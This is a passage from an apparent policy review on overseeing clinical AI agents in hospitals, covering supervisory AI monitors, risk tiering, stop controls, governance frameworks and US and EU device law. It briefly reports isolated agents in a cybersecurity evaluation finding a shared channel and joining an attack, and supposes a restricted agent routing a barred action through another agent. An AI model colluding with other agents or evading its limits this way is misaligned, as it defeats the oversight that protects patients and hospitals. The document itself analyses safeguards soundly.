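The most ambitious plan is to have one AI check another. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding a programme, ADVOCATE, to build an agent that looks after people with heart disease between visits. The agent would answer questions, arrange appointments and change existing prescriptions for conditions such as heart failure. A supervisory agent would monitor it continuously.

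ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes a supervisor that assesses the risk, urgency, accuracy and uncertainty of the clinical agent's output, then lets an action proceed or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor triggers a hard stop and puts the agent into a "safe mode". The call states the aim of moving beyond the current practice in which clinicians approve outputs before they affect care.

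ARPA-H has since chosen the teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Stanford University is building the supervisor, which has three stages that use increasing amounts of computing power. A filter looks for unusual outputs, a set of rules screens them, and an auditing agent researches the difficult cases and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. One of the clinical agents, from the company Updoc, has its own set of rules, written by clinicians, that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect.

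By the end of the second year, the clinical agent's serious error rate must be below 3%, and the supervisor must score above 95% at judging the agent's accuracy. Suppose the agent makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 actions, and the supervisor recognises 95% of the errors and 95% of the correct actions. Clinicians would then review about 77 actions instead of all 1,000. Those 77 would include 28 or 29 of the errors, and the supervisor would miss the other one or two.

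However, the result depends on how ARPA-H defines the 95%. If it means the share of verdicts that are correct, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97% in this example without stopping any errors. The evaluators, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, should therefore separately report the share of errors caught and the share of correct actions wrongly stopped.

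The supervisor may also miss the same errors as the clinical agent. ARPA-H requires the two to be developed and trained separately, partly so that the supervisor doesn't simply agree with the agent. This should help, but not with mistakes in the records that both read. If a medication list is outdated, calling the pharmacy might catch more errors than using a more capable supervisor.

Some early evidence supports using layers of AI checks. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) tested a hierarchy of AI agents on five health-care safety benchmarks and found that it outperformed single agents and conventional oversight methods. But adding feedback from doctors raised the hierarchy's performance on medical triage from 40% to 60%, so the AI layers alone had left many errors for people to correct.

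ADVOCATE's large trials with real patients won't start before 2028. Teams led by Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will put the agents into health systems, and the plan is to compare patients who get the agent with those who get usual care. That comparison could show whether the clinical agent and its AI supervisor together help patients, but not how much of the safety comes from the supervisor. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same clinical agent under AI supervision and under physicians' approval.

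### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Most of these designs need a way to decide which actions a person should review. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that hospitals should sort an agent's permissions by what it could break, considering whether staff can reverse the action, whether it touches a live system of record, and how far its effects spread before anyone sees them. This improves on rules based only on who may see which data. But Hughes gives too little weight to what an agent can read, since an agent that can't change anything can still expose a patient's record.

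*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) bases oversight on a broader set of criteria: how serious the harm would be, whether it is reversible and urgent, how uncertain the output is or how much it conflicts with the clinician's view, and whether bias could affect the decision. A reversible task with little uncertainty gets a brief check, while irreversible or time-critical decisions may need a second reviewer. The paper would let software schedule follow-up under fixed rules but never decide a chemotherapy dose. A task moves to a stricter category when the patient becomes unstable or data are missing.

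*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* likewise recommends basing approval thresholds on clinical risk. It says low-risk work, such as monitoring laboratory values and identifying missing tests, could run automatically.

A reversible action can still be dangerous if nobody notices it. Staff can undo a dose change in the EHR with one click, but that doesn't undo the effects of weeks on the wrong dose. Liu and Liu therefore distinguish reversing an action from recovering the patient's care. Recovery depends on the patient's physical reserves, whether staff can reach her in time, and whether they have enough reliable information to see that something is wrong.

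In a related paper on robots and other AI that acts physically on patients, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, break recoverability into whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for it, and whether its consequences are limited. These questions work well for software too. They give roughly the following results for the potassium agent:

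| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can staff recover? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a repeat test | An unnecessary needle stick | Yes, by cancelling it before the patient attends | Sampled audit |
| Lower the spironolactone dose | Less protection for the heart | Only if someone notices in time | Approval by a clinician and the patient |
| Tell the patient about the new dose | She takes the wrong amount | Partly, by calling her | Approval, plus a check of the address |
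| File the result as needing no action | A dangerous level goes untreated | Only if someone notices in time | A fixed rule outside the agent |

Filing a result may be the most dangerous of these actions, even though it is the easiest to undo in the software. A hospital that sorted actions only by whether the EHR can undo them would give filing the least attention.

### How much work does flagging save?

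Suppose again that an agent takes 400 actions a day and gets 8 wrong. If clinicians spend one minute reviewing each action, they need 6.7 hours a day. If they catch 60% of the errors, they stop 4.8 and miss 3.2 on an average day.

Now suppose a program flags 60 actions for closer review, including 6 of the 8 errors. At three minutes each, the reviews take 3 hours. If the extra time raises the detection rate to 80%, the clinicians again stop 4.8 errors. They miss 1.2 of the flagged errors and both unflagged ones. The total missed is 3.2, as before, but the clinicians do less than half the work.

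The benefit depends heavily on how well the program chooses the 60 actions:

| Errors among the 60 flagged actions | Errors caught | Errors missed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 (the average if flags are random) | 1.0 | 7.0 |

In this example, flagging has to find at least three quarters of the errors to match a review of every action. The comparison also depends on whether clinicians catch more errors when they have more time. If they caught only a third of the errors in the actions they reviewed, however much time they had, they would miss 5.3 errors when reviewing everything and 6 when reviewing only the flagged actions. A third is close to the figure in the study of drafted messages.

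Flagging may help reviewers stay alert, since one flagged action in ten is wrong, compared with one in 50 overall. But no one checks the 340 unflagged actions. A hospital might accept this if the errors among them are unnecessary blood tests, but not if they are wrong doses. A program that flags actions by potential harm could therefore be better for patients than one that finds more errors in total.

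The hospital also has to find out which errors the program misses. Clinicians could check 20 random unflagged actions a day at three minutes each, which brings the total to 4 hours. If two of the 340 unflagged actions were errors and clinicians caught 80% of the errors they checked, they would find one about every 11 working days. If flagging got worse and missed four errors instead, they would find one about every five days, so they could need months to be fairly sure that flagging had worsened.

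### The scope of practice and the safety case

A hospital has to record its decisions about checking an agent's work, and its reasons for them. Liu and Liu, whose viewpoint defines levels A0 to A4, propose two documents for this. An automation scope of practice lists what an agent may do and under what conditions, like a nurse's scope of practice. An autonomy safety case sets out the evidence for giving the agent that authority in a particular deployment, and the risks that remain.

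Pan and colleagues describe how to draw up an earlier version of the scope of practice. The hospital splits the workflow into separate tasks, gives each a provisional category, applies the criteria for harm and uncertainty, and then decides who may act on the output and who must approve it. An entry for the potassium agent might look like this:

- Permission: order a repeat potassium test within three days, without approval.
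- Conditions: the reading is between 5.5 and 5.9, kidney function is stable, the patient has reported no symptoms, and the medication list is current.
- Otherwise: send the case to the doctor on duty.
- Responsible person: the clinic's medical director.

The safety case for this entry would have to show that the agent follows the entry at this clinic. The clinic could run the agent on 500 past results without letting it place orders, and have doctors check what it would have done. If they found no wrong orders, the true error rate would probably be below 0.6%. The safety case would also list what the test couldn't cover, such as patients who never turn up for the repeat test. A vendor's results from another hospital would be useful background, but they wouldn't show that the agent reads this clinic's medication lists correctly.

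When the supporting conditions fail, Liu and Liu would have the hospital withhold, downgrade or suspend the agent's actions. For the potassium agent, this could work as follows:

1. If one patient's kidney result is missing, the agent withholds the order and passes her case to a doctor.
2. If the vendor updates the model or the guideline changes, test ordering drops from A3 to A2 for all patients until the clinic has repeated its checks.
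3. If results start appearing under the wrong patients' names, the clinic suspends all the agent's orders and messages.

In their paper on recoverability, Liu and Liu argue that such restrictions should take effect automatically, because an alert alone doesn't change what an agent can do. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions or the limits that trigger a restriction. They describe four states: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendation only and human control. In an emergency, the system could move directly to human control. Monitoring and the ledger of obligations should keep running, because patients might otherwise wait for repeat tests that nobody was tracking.

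These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown that they make care safer. Liu and Liu say their examples don't establish reliability or safety, and they call for studies of how much work the documents create. A small clinic may not have the staff to maintain a safety case for each permission. A hospital that has already bought an agent might write the safety case to justify the purchase, so someone outside the project should review it.

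In *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests a simpler record that names a responsible person for each agent and lists what the agent may do with and without approval. He also points out that limiting agents one at a time may not stop them from acting together. In OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Hospital agents do far more modest work, but a potassium agent that may not message patients might still ask a scheduling agent to do it. The scope of practice should therefore also cover what an agent may ask other agents to do.

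### What a reviewer needs

Every design eventually relies on a person who can recognise a wrong action and stop it, and the hospital has to schedule enough time for that work. If a clinic counts on 3 hours of review a day but adds no staff, doctors will fit the reviews between appointments and the assumed 80% detection rate will probably fall. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewing and editing took considerable effort even in a simulation, partly because the AI wrote longer notes than the clinicians.

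The doctor also needs information that doesn't come only from the agent. Guardrailed AMIE's cockpit shows the original transcript beside the note for this reason. For a proposed spironolactone change, the screen should show the potassium trend, the latest kidney function, the date of the medication list, whether the laboratory suspects a spoiled sample, and what the agent couldn't find out. The doctor could also enter the dose she would choose before seeing the agent's suggestion, since physicians catch AI errors more reliably when they already have their own answer. This would slow her down, so it makes more sense for dose changes than for repeat tests.

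Authority means that a reviewer can reject the agent's plan and do something else. If she wants to call the patient first, the system has to let her hold the order. A nurse who spots a wrong dose should be able to pause the order without first finding a doctor. The hospital also shouldn't judge reviewers by how many actions they approve per hour, because that will discourage them from rejecting actions when they should.

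Finally, the stop control has to work in the middle of a task. Suppose a doctor stops the potassium agent after it has lowered the dose but before it has told the patient. The record shows the new dose while the patient is still taking the old one. A useful stop control would block further actions, list those that had already taken effect and show which ones a person still needed to finish or undo. Liu and Liu recommend testing interruption and takeover before relying on them. A hospital could do this on a copy of its record system by halting the agent at random points and timing how long a clinician takes to work out what the patient has been told and which dose she is taking.

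## Which governance frameworks have been proposed for hospitals and the professions?

A hospital deciding what its potassium agent may do can borrow some of its rules from voluntary frameworks published by medical associations, researchers, an accreditor and at least one government. These frameworks partly fill a gap in the United States, which had no whole-of-government strategy for overseeing AI, according to the AMA (2024). Industry groups have since written guidance on agents in the absence of federal regulation, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026).

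Hospitals already have committees that approve software, but *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that these committees weren't designed for systems that "initiate actions in the world". A committee reviewing a risk score mainly has to judge whether the score is accurate. A committee reviewing an agent also has to decide which actions to allow, whose account the agent uses and who can stop it. The guide's examples include Epic's Chart with Art, which can search clinical data on its own and fill in order sets, and inbox tools that can be configured to send replies to patients.

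### Authority that an agent has to earn

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for agents that take on clinical functions. Its central principle is that an agent must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Vaidya adds that the agent must maintain high-quality performance, so good results at launch wouldn't be enough.

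The framework's four questions cover the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may do so and who is accountable for its actions. The AMA will use them to guide its own approach to agents. It has taken separate positions on liability and on the form of FDA oversight it prefers. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes the liability position as building on the AMA's governance guidance.

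If a clinic had written the scope of practice and safety case that Liu and Liu propose, it could already answer such questions about its potassium agent. The AMA mostly adds influence, because it brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies.

The principle also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the agent to act. Xu, Ko and Kvedar found that none of 29 clinical agents had evidence from a prospective study with a comparator. If the AMA expects evidence of that kind, very few of today's agents would qualify for any authority to act.

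#### What the AMA decided in June and August

The AMA sounded stricter four months earlier, at its annual meeting in June, when delegates adopted policies under which AI should be, in the AMA's words, "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". The delegates also told AMA leaders to push for laws requiring AI tools to work at the treating physician's direction and come with auditable data on safety and efficacy. Part of the pressure came from Texas, where doctors had opposed AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool and asked their delegates to raise the matter nationally, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

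The June policies are more specific about explanation. Henry reports that they call for physicians to get enough information to judge a recommendation, which may include the data sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. The AMA plans to develop standards for this with specialty societies, regulators and developers. A grade would help physicians using the potassium agent, because a link to a guideline looks equally authoritative whether the passage is based on large trials or on expert opinion.

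The AMA also wants yearly reviews of the AI tools that insurers use to judge claims. Such reviews would make sense for agents that treat patients, and the October requirement to maintain performance may imply them.

In August the AMA published a broader statement, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), with support from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology and advancing the profession. These responsibilities are too general for a clinic to use in deciding what its AI agent may do.

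Two parts of the AMA's August statement apply to agents. Physicians would help decide which work stays physician-led, which work technology can safely support, and where human oversight remains essential. The AMA also wants the profession to preserve the independent expertise that oversight depends on. This is sensible because the physicians who corrected CORA's wrong answers were the ones who had already answered correctly on their own. But the statement includes no method for preserving that expertise. A teaching hospital could, for example, have trainees decide what to do about some potassium results before they see the agent's plan.

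### Keeping track of agents until they retire

A hospital may find it harder to keep track of many agents than to approve one. Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, whose lifecycle framework includes the limits on memory and access described earlier, call this problem agent sprawl. As departments and vendors add agents, the hospital ends up with duplicates, agents nobody is responsible for, inconsistent controls, and permissions that remain active after the job they were meant for has ended.

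If a heart failure clinic and a laboratory each install an agent that follows up abnormal potassium results, both agents might order a repeat test for the same patient, which would waste her time. Telling each agent to skip results that the other is handling could be worse, because both might then skip her result.

The lifecycle framework has five parts:

- A registry gives every agent an identity and a defined role.
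- A coordinating layer controls how agents pass work across departments.
- Limits on context and memory restrict the patient data each agent holds.
- Software enforces the rules while an agent runs and can shut it off.
- Retirement includes cancelling the agent's credentials and recording that in the audit log.

Hospitals can easily neglect to retire agents they no longer use. Staff notice when an agent stops doing something they need, but nobody has much reason to notice that an unused agent can still open charts. With a registry, a hospital could review each agent's purpose every six months and switch off those that no department claims.

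Prakash and colleagues based the framework on governance standards, security research and health-care compliance rules. They describe a maturity model so that hospitals can adopt it in stages. They tested it only in the simulation described earlier, in which an organisation that stopped halfway lost most of the benefit. If that result is even roughly right, a hospital should be wary of starting a long programme it may not finish. It might do better to apply every control to two or three agents than one control to all of them.

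The AMA's toolkit for health systems, developed with the consultancy Manatt Health, covers an earlier stage. Its eight steps begin with making an executive accountable and forming a working group, and later include vendor evaluation and monitoring. It is a reasonable starting point for a hospital with no AI policy, though none of the eight headings mentions retiring a tool.

### Guidance from WHO, the Joint Commission and Singapore

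The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health-care providers. It builds on principles WHO set out in 2021, including that people should remain in control of medical decisions, AI should be transparent and explainable, and patients' privacy and consent need protection.

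WHO recommends that independent auditors examine models after release if organisations deploy them on a large scale, and publish results broken down by characteristics such as age, race or disability. An agent's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group, such as older patients if they have longer medication lists and the potassium agent handles long lists badly. But WHO wrote mainly about models that produce content, before clinical agents were common, so the guidance contains little about software that places orders.

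*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (September 2025) is joint guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals monitor a tool more closely the nearer it is to patient care, tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and use contracts to restrict how vendors use patient data.

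The reporting element could be especially valuable for agents. Hospitals would report AI-related safety events confidentially and without identifying details, so that others could learn from them. For example, a vendor's update might make the potassium agent misread results from one brand of laboratory analyser. Each of 50 hospitals might see one strange order and blame it on chance, but 50 reports in the same month would reveal the pattern.

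The guidance covers AI tools in general and does not grade them by autonomy. A hospital could therefore follow all seven elements and still have no rule on whether an agent may lower a dose without approval. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Hospitals may take the certification more seriously than other voluntary schemes because the Joint Commission also accredits hospitals.

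In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which covers agents in every industry. It recommends that organisations assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help users act responsibly. Specific measures include restricting an agent's tools and data, testing it before launch, introducing it gradually, and requiring a person's approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

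Organisations should also check regularly whether their human oversight works. This is probably the most useful recommendation in these documents, given how many AI mistakes physicians miss. A hospital that followed it would have to measure how often its own doctors catch AI mistakes.

Someone still has to adapt the Singapore framework to medicine. Without a clinician's advice, software engineers might classify filing a potassium result as low-stakes because it is easy to undo.

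### How the frameworks compare

The table groups the AMA's documents together because they are meant to be complementary.

| Framework | Autonomy | Explanation | Patient data | Oversight | Evidence that it makes care safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, 2024–2026 | Assistive only (June); authority earned through evidence (October) | Reasons and sources that a physician can evaluate | Privacy principles | Physicians direct AI and help decide where oversight is essential | None known |
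| Prakash and colleagues, 2026 | Limits for each agent, enforced by software | Audit logs | Limits on context and memory | Registry, shut-off and retirement | Simulation only |
| WHO, 2024 | People control medical decisions | Transparency and explainability as principles | Privacy and valid consent | Independent audits after release | None known |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | No levels | Telling patients when AI affects their care | Security measures and limits in contracts | Monitoring according to risk, shared safety reports | None known |
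| Singapore, 2026 | Limits set in advance, with approval at checkpoints | Information for users and traceable actions | Access restricted to what the agent needs | Accountable people, and checks on whether oversight works | None known |

No published study seems to compare hospitals that follow any of these frameworks with hospitals that don't. Such a study would be difficult because hospitals that volunteer for a framework are probably more careful already. Researchers could avoid this problem by introducing one framework at hospitals in a random sequence and counting the wrong orders that reach patients before and after.

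The frameworks agree that someone should be accountable for each system, that riskier uses need closer attention, and that monitoring has to continue after launch. This agreement is only weak evidence that the advice is right, because the organisations draw on much of the same earlier work. But a hospital can adopt these points without first choosing between frameworks.

They agree less about explanation, though a hospital needs what both propose. The AMA wants physicians to be able to evaluate a recommendation, while Prakash and colleagues concentrate on records of what an agent did.

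Patient data is another weak area. The Minnesota Medical Association (2026) notes that US privacy laws apply to the patient information AI systems use, but weren't written for model training or for systems from which nobody can retrieve and delete a patient's information. A framework that only calls for compliance with privacy law leaves both problems unsolved.

### Physician direction or growing autonomy?

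The frameworks conflict most over whether physicians should stay in charge of everything an agent does or whether its autonomy should grow with the evidence. The AMA's June policies lean towards physician control, while its October principle leans towards growing autonomy.

The two are compatible if "direction" means that a physician sets the rules. A medical director could then authorise the potassium agent to order repeat tests within fixed limits once it had done well in trials, which would be A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. But if the treating physician has to direct each use for each patient, the agent can never get past A2, however good the evidence. The wording allows either reading, so a hospital trying to comply would need to know which one the AMA intends.

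Other proposals go much further. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) summarises a proposal to license AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. The proposal links the shortage of clinicians to the rapid progress of AI, two problems that policymakers usually treat separately. In an expert discussion published by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman suggests that a federal office certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard, with benchmarks that draw on the bodies that accredit hospitals and doctors' training. Both ideas need legislation, but they share the AMA's October premise that performance should determine authority.

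The AMA doesn't accept that conclusion. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out its policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence, and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that it still insists that humans must stay in the loop. In response to an article in JAMA, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also requires human judgement and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

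That is true of medicine as a whole, but hospitals give agents permission one task at a time. Ordering a repeat potassium test takes little intuition, while changing the spironolactone dose takes a good deal of judgement. Whyte's argument therefore supports keeping physicians in charge of dose changes, but it gives little reason to make them approve every blood test.

The case would be harder if a large trial found that patients whose doses were adjusted by an agent had fewer hospital admissions than patients whose doses were adjusted by doctors. Under the June policies, the agent would remain an assistant, while the October principle would seem to justify giving it the authority to act. The AMA would have to choose between them. A patient who waits two months for an appointment might well prefer the October principle.

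For now, the choice may matter less than it seems. EMARKETER expects health-care providers to keep a human in the loop anyway, because malpractice questions remain unresolved.

### How much evidence would be enough?

None of these frameworks has a published numerical threshold for giving an agent more autonomy, though Utah's prescription pilot sets a number of cases for each of its first two phases. To set its own threshold, a hospital would have to choose an acceptable error rate and then work out how many cases it needs.

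Suppose a clinic decides that the potassium agent may order repeat tests alone if it makes a harmful mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. To be about 95% confident that the rate is that low, the clinic would need roughly 3,000 cases with no harmful mistake. If it gets five mildly raised potassium results a week, that would take more than 11 years. Twenty similar clinics sharing their results could do it in about seven months. But if the vendor updated the model every six months, they would have to start again before they finished, unless they could show that the old results still applied.

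The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful mistake. If they recognise only a third, 3,000 apparently clean cases would be compatible with a true rate of about three harmful mistakes per 1,000 cases.

Doctors make mistakes too, so perfection may be the wrong standard. A clinic could instead require the agent to do better than current practice. If clinicians handle 2% of results wrongly and the agent 1%, a randomised comparison would need about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If errors of all kinds count, this is easier to achieve than the 3,000 clean cases, but it would provide little evidence about rare, serious harm. An agent could make half as many mistakes as doctors and still be worse for patients if its mistakes were more dangerous.

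A hospital also needs a threshold for withdrawing an agent's authority. If the threshold for regaining authority were the same, an agent performing close to it might gain and lose authority every month by chance. Setting the threshold for regaining authority somewhat higher would avoid most of these changes.

### Objections to the frameworks

#### Small hospitals can't afford them

A director of AI and data governance leads the AI steering committee at Community Health Network, which includes the chief medical, financial and information officers, the chief physician executive and technical staff, according to HealthLeaders. If eight people each spent two hours a month on such a committee, that would take 192 hours a year, not counting time spent testing agents. In a 25-bed rural hospital, one person may do several of the committee members' jobs, and nobody may specialise in AI.

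Evidence from older software suggests the worry is justified. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey of US hospitals. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to have made these checks.

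Supporters can reply that hospitals could share much of the work. Those using the same agent and record system could form a joint committee, pool their test results and send error reports to the same place. Each would still need a short local check, because its medication lists and laboratory feeds may differ. A small hospital can also refuse to give agents any standing permission. It then needs less evidence, but its few doctors have to approve every action, even though an agent acting alone could help most where doctors are few. Outside funding for shared testing would probably help these hospitals more than another framework.

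#### Hospitals may only comply on paper

A hospital can appoint a committee and approve a policy without changing patient care. The hospital in the Ontario breach had a policy against using personal email addresses for meeting invitations, but the breach still happened. In the two NHS deployments described earlier, the paperwork was also better than the staff preparation.

This objection is strong against frameworks that mainly require documents, but weaker against rules that software enforces, such as credentials that stop working when a hospital retires an agent. Certifiers could also ask for demonstrations that a hospital would struggle to give if it had only done the paperwork. For example, they could give staff ten minutes to list every agent with access to patient records, stop one in the middle of a task, and find the last order a doctor rejected.

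#### Doctors are protecting their own jobs

Doctors have an obvious interest in rules that require a doctor's involvement. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) includes an "Anti-Protectionism" finding that regulations must not serve to protect the economic interests of human incumbents. Some of the profession's language gives grounds for suspecting self-interest. For a meeting it organised with the AMA, DiMe warned that scope of practice might otherwise be set "by markets and regulation instead of by the profession".

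The AMA's best reply, from its August statement, is that the aim isn't to preserve every task physicians perform today. Its critics have interests too. The technology investor Joe Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute, and companies that sell clinical agents would gain from looser rules. A financial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. A rule that a physician must approve every dose change can benefit doctors and still prevent harm.

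The objection is strongest on the question of who judges the evidence. An independent evaluator would be better placed than physicians, who would be ruling on a competitor, or vendors, who would be ruling on their own product, to decide when the evidence justifies giving an agent authority. The AMA already wants independent assessment of explainability. It could take the same approach to autonomy and state in advance which trial results would persuade it to let an agent order a blood test or change a dose without a physician's approval.

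## What does the law require, and who is liable when an agent harms a patient?

Hospitals have to follow the law on medical devices and negligence, even if they ignore voluntary frameworks. In the United States, software that only advises clinicians can often avoid regulation as a medical device, while an agent that changes treatment on its own probably can't. European law treats more clinical software as a medical device, though the EU AI Act's main requirements for such devices don't apply yet. Courts have decided very few cases about AI that harmed a patient, and none of the liability rules were designed for agents.

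### When is an agent a medical device in the United States?

American law defines a medical device by its intended use. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a vendor's marketing can matter as much as its code. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including programs that schedule appointments and most programs that only store or display records. It also exempted clinical decision support that meets all four of these conditions:

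1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

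An advisory version of the potassium agent could probably meet the first condition, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a single laboratory result as medical information. It treats continuous sensor readings as a pattern. If the agent also examined the patient's heart tracing for signs of high potassium, it would lose the exemption.

The fourth condition is usually the hardest for AI to meet. The FDA recommends telling the clinician what the software is for, which data it needs, how its logic works (explained in plain language), how the developer tested it, and which of this patient's data are missing. For the potassium agent, that would mean showing the result of 5.9, the earlier 4.8, the kidney function, the date of the medication list and the relevant guideline passage. A doctor could then reach her own conclusion without knowing how the language model works internally.

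In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on this test. The old guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change is sensible because adding inappropriate options to a list doesn't make a good recommendation safer. But the software is still subject to the device rules, and the FDA can decide to enforce them without Congress.

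The guidance is stricter about emergencies because a clinician who must act within minutes may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. There might not be time at a potassium of 7.0, for example, though there is at 5.9 if the patient feels well.

#### Why an agent that acts fits the test badly

Congress wrote the exemption for software that makes recommendations to a professional. An agent that lowers a dose under standing permission isn't recommending anything, and nobody reviews the basis of its decision before the dose changes. A message telling the patient her new dose also fails the third condition, because she isn't a health professional.

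Agents that wait for approval are harder to classify. At level A2, the potassium agent shows a recommendation with an order attached, and a vendor could argue that the doctor still makes the decision. That argument seems reasonable for one order shown with its evidence, but less convincing for a plan that took 27 tool calls, because the doctor would have to check what the agent searched for and what it left out. The agent's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced the plan.

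The test also depends on what the maker intends rather than on how doctors use the software. A physician who approves 40 orders in a row without reading them is relying primarily on the software, but this doesn't by itself make the software a device. A product can therefore comply with the law while clinicians use it in the way the law was meant to prevent.

The FDA looks at each function of a product separately, much as autonomy levels apply to single actions. The potassium agent's functions would probably divide as follows:

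| Function | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Retrieve and display earlier results | Not a device |
| Recommend a repeat test to a doctor and show the evidence | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| Prepare a dose change for a doctor's approval | Uncertain |
| Order a test because of the result, without approval | Probably a device |
| Lower a dose without approval | Device |
| Advise the patient directly about her dose | Probably a device |

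The maker of a medical device usually needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it, unless the device is low-risk. The FDA authorised the software for diabetic eye disease in 2018 through a route for new types of device with moderate risk. The software answered one question from one kind of image, so the company could test it against a clear standard. An agent that picks its own steps is much harder to test in this way, because its maker can't list everything it might do.

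Updates are a further problem. A company can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so it doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. The plan must describe the changes and how the company will test them, but a company that builds its agent on another firm's language model may not know what will change in the next version.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and not impose monitoring duties out of proportion to a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because hospitals have trouble finding flaws in an opaque system. Both positions leave the monitoring to someone else. The hospitals have a point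 about faults that only the vendor can see, but the vendor can't see local problems such as a hospital's out-of-date medication lists.

The AMA has asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI that would protect patients while supporting innovation. Almost everyone in this debate could accept that principle, but they disagree about which actions are risky enough to need authorisation. A new framework would be more useful if it classified agents by what they can change without approval. Its reach would be limited, because the FDA oversees only software that counts as a medical device.

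### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other software is in class I. Makers can certify ordinary class I software themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess software in the higher classes.

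Unlike American law, the EU regulation has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can review. A tool that recommends a repeat potassium test could be exempt in the US but need a notified body's assessment in the EU. An agent that adjusts heart failure drugs would probably fall into class IIb or III. Rule 11 shares a weakness with the American test, because it is written for software that provides information while somebody else decides.

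#### Which agents are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as most AI software in class IIa or above does. The Act also lists some other uses as high-risk, including triaging patients in emergencies.

Many clinical agents fall outside both groups. An agent that only books appointments or transcribes consultations usually isn't a medical device. A hospital may still have to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, because the Act requires this for most systems that interact directly with people.

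Four articles matter most for a high-risk agent:

- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system clear enough for hospitals to interpret its output, with instructions on its accuracy, limits and oversight.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.
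- Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but telling doctors about the bias doesn't stop them from having it. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Even if a vendor supplies a warning, an override and a stop button, the hospital's doctors might still miss two thirds of the agent's mistakes.

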